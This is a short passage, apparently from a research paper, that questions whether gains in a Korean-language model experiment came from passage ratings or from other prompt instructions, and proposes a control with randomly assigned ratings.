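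It is also unclear how much of the Korean gain came from the ratings, because the prompt that explains them also tells the model to prefer passages originally written in Korean and to answer briefly in Korean. Running the same prompt with randomly assigned ratings would show whether the models were using the ratings or mainly following the other instructions.
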